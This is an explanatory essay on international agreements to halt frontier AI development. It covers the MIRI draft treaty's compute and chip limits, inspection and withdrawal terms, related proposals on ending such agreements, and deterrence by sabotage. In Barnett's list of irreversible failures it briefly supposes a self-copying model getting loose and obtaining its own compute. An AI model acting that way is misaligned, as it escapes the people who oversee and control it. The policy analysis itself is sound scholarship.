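Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out what a full halt would require in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. Like Barnett, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and they think it could plausibly cause human extinction if developers built it before learning to control it. They concede that the political will for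 such an agreement does not yet exist.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. Training the Emirati model Falcon 180B took almost four times that many in 2023, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times that many in 2025. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show its code and data to the agreement's technical staff, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The staff could make exceptions for uses they considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

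Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10^23 calculations to train them further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Someone who stayed under the chip limit could hardly break the training limit, because 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24.

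Better methods would change this calculation. Even at the slow end of estimates of progress, the same 16 chips could, after three years, do in 27 days what had taken them two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general models much more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they fear that a single discovery could undo years of limits. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven.

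The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council on which each had a veto. In an emergency the director of the technical staff could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Neither country could relax the limits alone. But if methods improved despite the research ban, the existing limits would become looser in practice, and either country could veto lowering them.

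### Compared with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scher and colleagues borrowed heavily from arms control treaties, and their draft's preamble follows the NPT's. But the draft distributes burdens very differently than the NPT does.

| | NPT | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Nuclear states may not pass on weapons, and other members may not acquire them | No member may train models above the limit |
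| Leading states | Five keep their weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament | The United States and China must stop too, but they run the agreement |
| Permitted uses | Peaceful nuclear energy, with IAEA safeguards for states without weapons | Existing models and small or specialized new ones, with monitoring of large chip clusters |
| States outside | Members may sell them nuclear material only under safeguards | Members would normally refuse them AI chips and chipmaking machines |
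| Leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and removal or disabling of large chip clusters |

The NPT did not require the five recognized nuclear powers to give up anything right away, and they have never negotiated the general disarmament it promised. The draft treaty, by contrast, asks the most of the United States and China, which have the most to lose. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, so China could not complain, as the Soviet Union did about the Baruch Plan, that the agreement preserved American dominance. Other countries, such as South Korea or the Emirates, might complain that they could recommend amendments but only members of the Executive Council could adopt them.

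States that did not join would lose access to chips and could also be attacked. Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions" against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence, including members and former members. They would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centers. They would have to explain each action publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and they could not take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such article, but the United States and Israel have still attacked Iranian nuclear sites.

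Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, needs special treatment because China does not recognize its government. The draft follows nuclear practice, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, even though it is not a party to the NPT. Taiwan could accept chip inspections the same way.

### What inspectors could check

The first task would be to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think data centers with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They think intelligence services could probably also find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 chips is far below what satellites can reveal, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants.

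A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could do limited damage. Its owner could break the agreement but would not come near the largest models of 2025, unless better methods made up for the shortfall in computation. Assuming that 16 chips would take two years to reach the draft's limit, the cluster would reach it in 12 days. It would take about eight months to match the computation used for GPT-4 and 16 years to match that used for Grok 4.

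Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Limiting chips to slow connections with each other, as Belfield suggests for exports, would largely rule out training. Inspectors could repeat some of the work a data center had declared and compare the results. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to securely report their own use may need another two to five years of development. Until then, inspectors would need physical access, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check well enough.

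Some data centers hold military or intelligence secrets, and neither government would want the other's inspectors inside. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at these sites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging, but an inspector with access to an intelligence agency's computers might learn far more than one who counts missiles.

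The draft allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so as written, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both countries would still have their own intelligence services, but the veto power is a serious weakness in an agreement between rivals.

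Research is harder to inspect than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. Small experiments are a particular problem. In an earlier study that Scher cites, Barnett found that around half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from research that used less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored.

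Small experiments are often misleading, though, so researchers need larger ones to learn which ideas work at scale. Someone who discovered a method in secret and wanted to use it in a large monitored data center would have to submit the code, and inspectors could then see that the method was new.

Governments could also watch the researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and speculates that criminalizing the work would reduce it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. Governments could fairly easily introduce interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for informants. Taiwan's nuclear program supports relying on informants, since Colonel Chang's evidence settled what the United States had failed to establish through years of questions. Automated review of a company's code and monitoring of how people use AI models need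 more development.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research itself. A government could then run a secret program without recruiting many scientists, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues allowed people to keep using existing models partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research dangerously. Developers have since automated more of their research, and OpenAI has rated Astra's hacking ability critical. A treaty signed now might therefore have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

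### How governments could lose the chance

Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Some involve hardware, such as chips spreading to too many owners or new factories opening in places nobody monitors. Others would defeat the training limit, for example if developers learned to train one model across many small clusters. The political dangers are that economies could come to depend on AI, companies could become powerful enough to block restrictions, and a war between the United States and China could end any negotiation.

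He considers five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse:

- Training methods keep improving.
- A new approach to AI needs far less computation for training, or existing models become dangerous when they run for longer on each problem.
- Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Someone releases such a model, or thieves copy it.
- A model that can copy itself and obtain its own computing power gets loose.

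Governments can't make researchers forget a method, and nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett is more hopeful about some of the political obstacles. A state that refuses inspectors today may accept them later, and leaders unwilling to enforce an agreement may change their minds.

Barnett advises governments to prepare early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. The same advice would apply in any year, so it is little evidence of how urgent the matter is now. But methods improve every year whether or not governments act, so waiting has a downside even if no dangerous model appears.

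Barnett would keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places and encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centers instead of owning them. American policy only partly fits this advice. The controls on chipmaking machines help keep production concentrated, but the limits on selling and renting chips to Chinese companies push those companies toward Chinese chips. Inspectors under a later treaty would then have to monitor a second supply chain.

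### How the agreement would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how members of an agreement would relax its limits or leave, which earlier proposals mostly neglected. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specifies what must be achieved before the whole treaty lapses. Most only explain how a single state can withdraw.

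A good condition for relaxing limits on AI is difficult to write. Treaty members could wait for a council of experts to declare further development safe, but the members might disagree with the experts about which risks matter. They could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident. A fixed date would be easy to verify, but it would encourage companies to prepare for a burst of training the day the limits ended.

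Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Scher and colleagues set no end date. They suggest waiting for signs such as a research field with years of success in making AI safe and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence.

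Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and is starting to build a data center for them. Members would want to be free to train larger models before the data center was finished. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

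This reasoning works for a limit so high that reaching it takes a large new data center, but not for the limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 12 days. An outsider could probably install that many chips in an existing building well within the four months.

The draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. During that time, the departing state would have to send its large chip clusters to places approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. The United States or China seems unlikely to do this after deciding that its vital interests required it to leave. North Korea ignored much weaker demands. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it stop.

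Under the definitions used here, both proposals are pauses because they provide for training to resume. The plan that accompanies the draft ends with a stage called "Safe implementation of superintelligence". Finke's version would end after five years unless members agreed to continue. The other could last for decades, since the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the limits.

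A pause or limit can last longer, or end sooner, than intended. The NPT began with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Sweden's moratorium, as Cole calls it, has also lasted. But the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, expired in 1936 after Japan gave notice.

Sweden's decision not to build a bomb lasted partly because so few Swedes still wanted one. An AI agreement would leave much more demand for what it banned. Companies would keep their chips and customers. Governments would fund research intended to make superintelligence safe to build, and if everything went as the agreement's supporters hoped, someone would eventually build it.

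### The gains from cheating and doubts about the danger

The stricter an arms limit is, the more a cheater stands to gain. If two countries may each keep 1,000 warheads and one secretly builds 800 more, the balance hardly changes, because the other can still retaliate. But 800 secret warheads could decide a war if both countries had promised to keep none. A complete halt to frontier training resembles the second case. A government that secretly trained a far stronger model after its rivals had stopped training might gain the decisive advantage that Patell and Guest describe.

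Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can win a race to superintelligence, since nobody knows how to control one. A leader who believes this has no reason to cheat, but a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or trusts the country's own engineers to manage it, still has a strong reason to. The agreement therefore depends on leaders in both countries being convinced of the danger and believing that the other side is too.

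A treaty to halt the race to superintelligence will be difficult to agree on because governments would have to act before anyone had seen a superintelligence, whereas they negotiated nuclear treaties after Hiroshima. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. This shows serious concern within the field, but most respondents gave a lower figure, and opinions cannot measure the risk.

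There is some precedent for acting early. Scher and colleagues mention the international protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, which banned them before armies had come to rely on them. But blinding lasers earned nobody much money, so they were easy to give up.

A government that doesn't expect AI to escape control could also support a halt, because slower development would leave more time to deal with unemployment and AI-assisted attacks. But a government concerned only with those problems might choose less drastic remedies. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest a gradual start. The United States and China could open an emergency line for AI incidents, share the locations of large data centers and notify each other of major training runs. A government that doubted the danger could accept these steps without giving up much, and they would make later limits easier to verify.

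### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect countries to restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Without verification, they argue, each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

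Hendrycks and colleagues predict what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that country kept control of the system or lost it. They might start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. A country that expected this would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly the situation between the great powers. To keep it stable, they propose that governments state in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

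The draft agreement also relies on the threat of force, but it defines violations in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues' approach would leave each government to decide when a rival's project had become intolerable, and AI improves too gradually for that point to be obvious.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims, using China as the country that feels threatened. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely. The second is that, if so, China is willing to carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives the second and third claims 60 percent each, so the probability of all three is about 25 percent.

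There are good reasons to doubt each step. Even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, so China might not feel helpless. China might expect to catch up soon after the Americans built superintelligence, or fear that a missile strike on American soil would start a nuclear war. The United States might think China was bluffing, or move its training to protected sites underground. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, and that China could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks.

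Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with ordinary security. Delaney points out that a government that wanted it to work would avoid protecting its AI companies too well, so that rivals could watch their progress and would not have to resort to missiles. The same weak defenses would make a dangerous model easier to steal.

Sabotage seems to delay nuclear programs more reliably than it ends them. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran kept its program, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. A threat may do more when it comes with an offer. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American data centers, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI.
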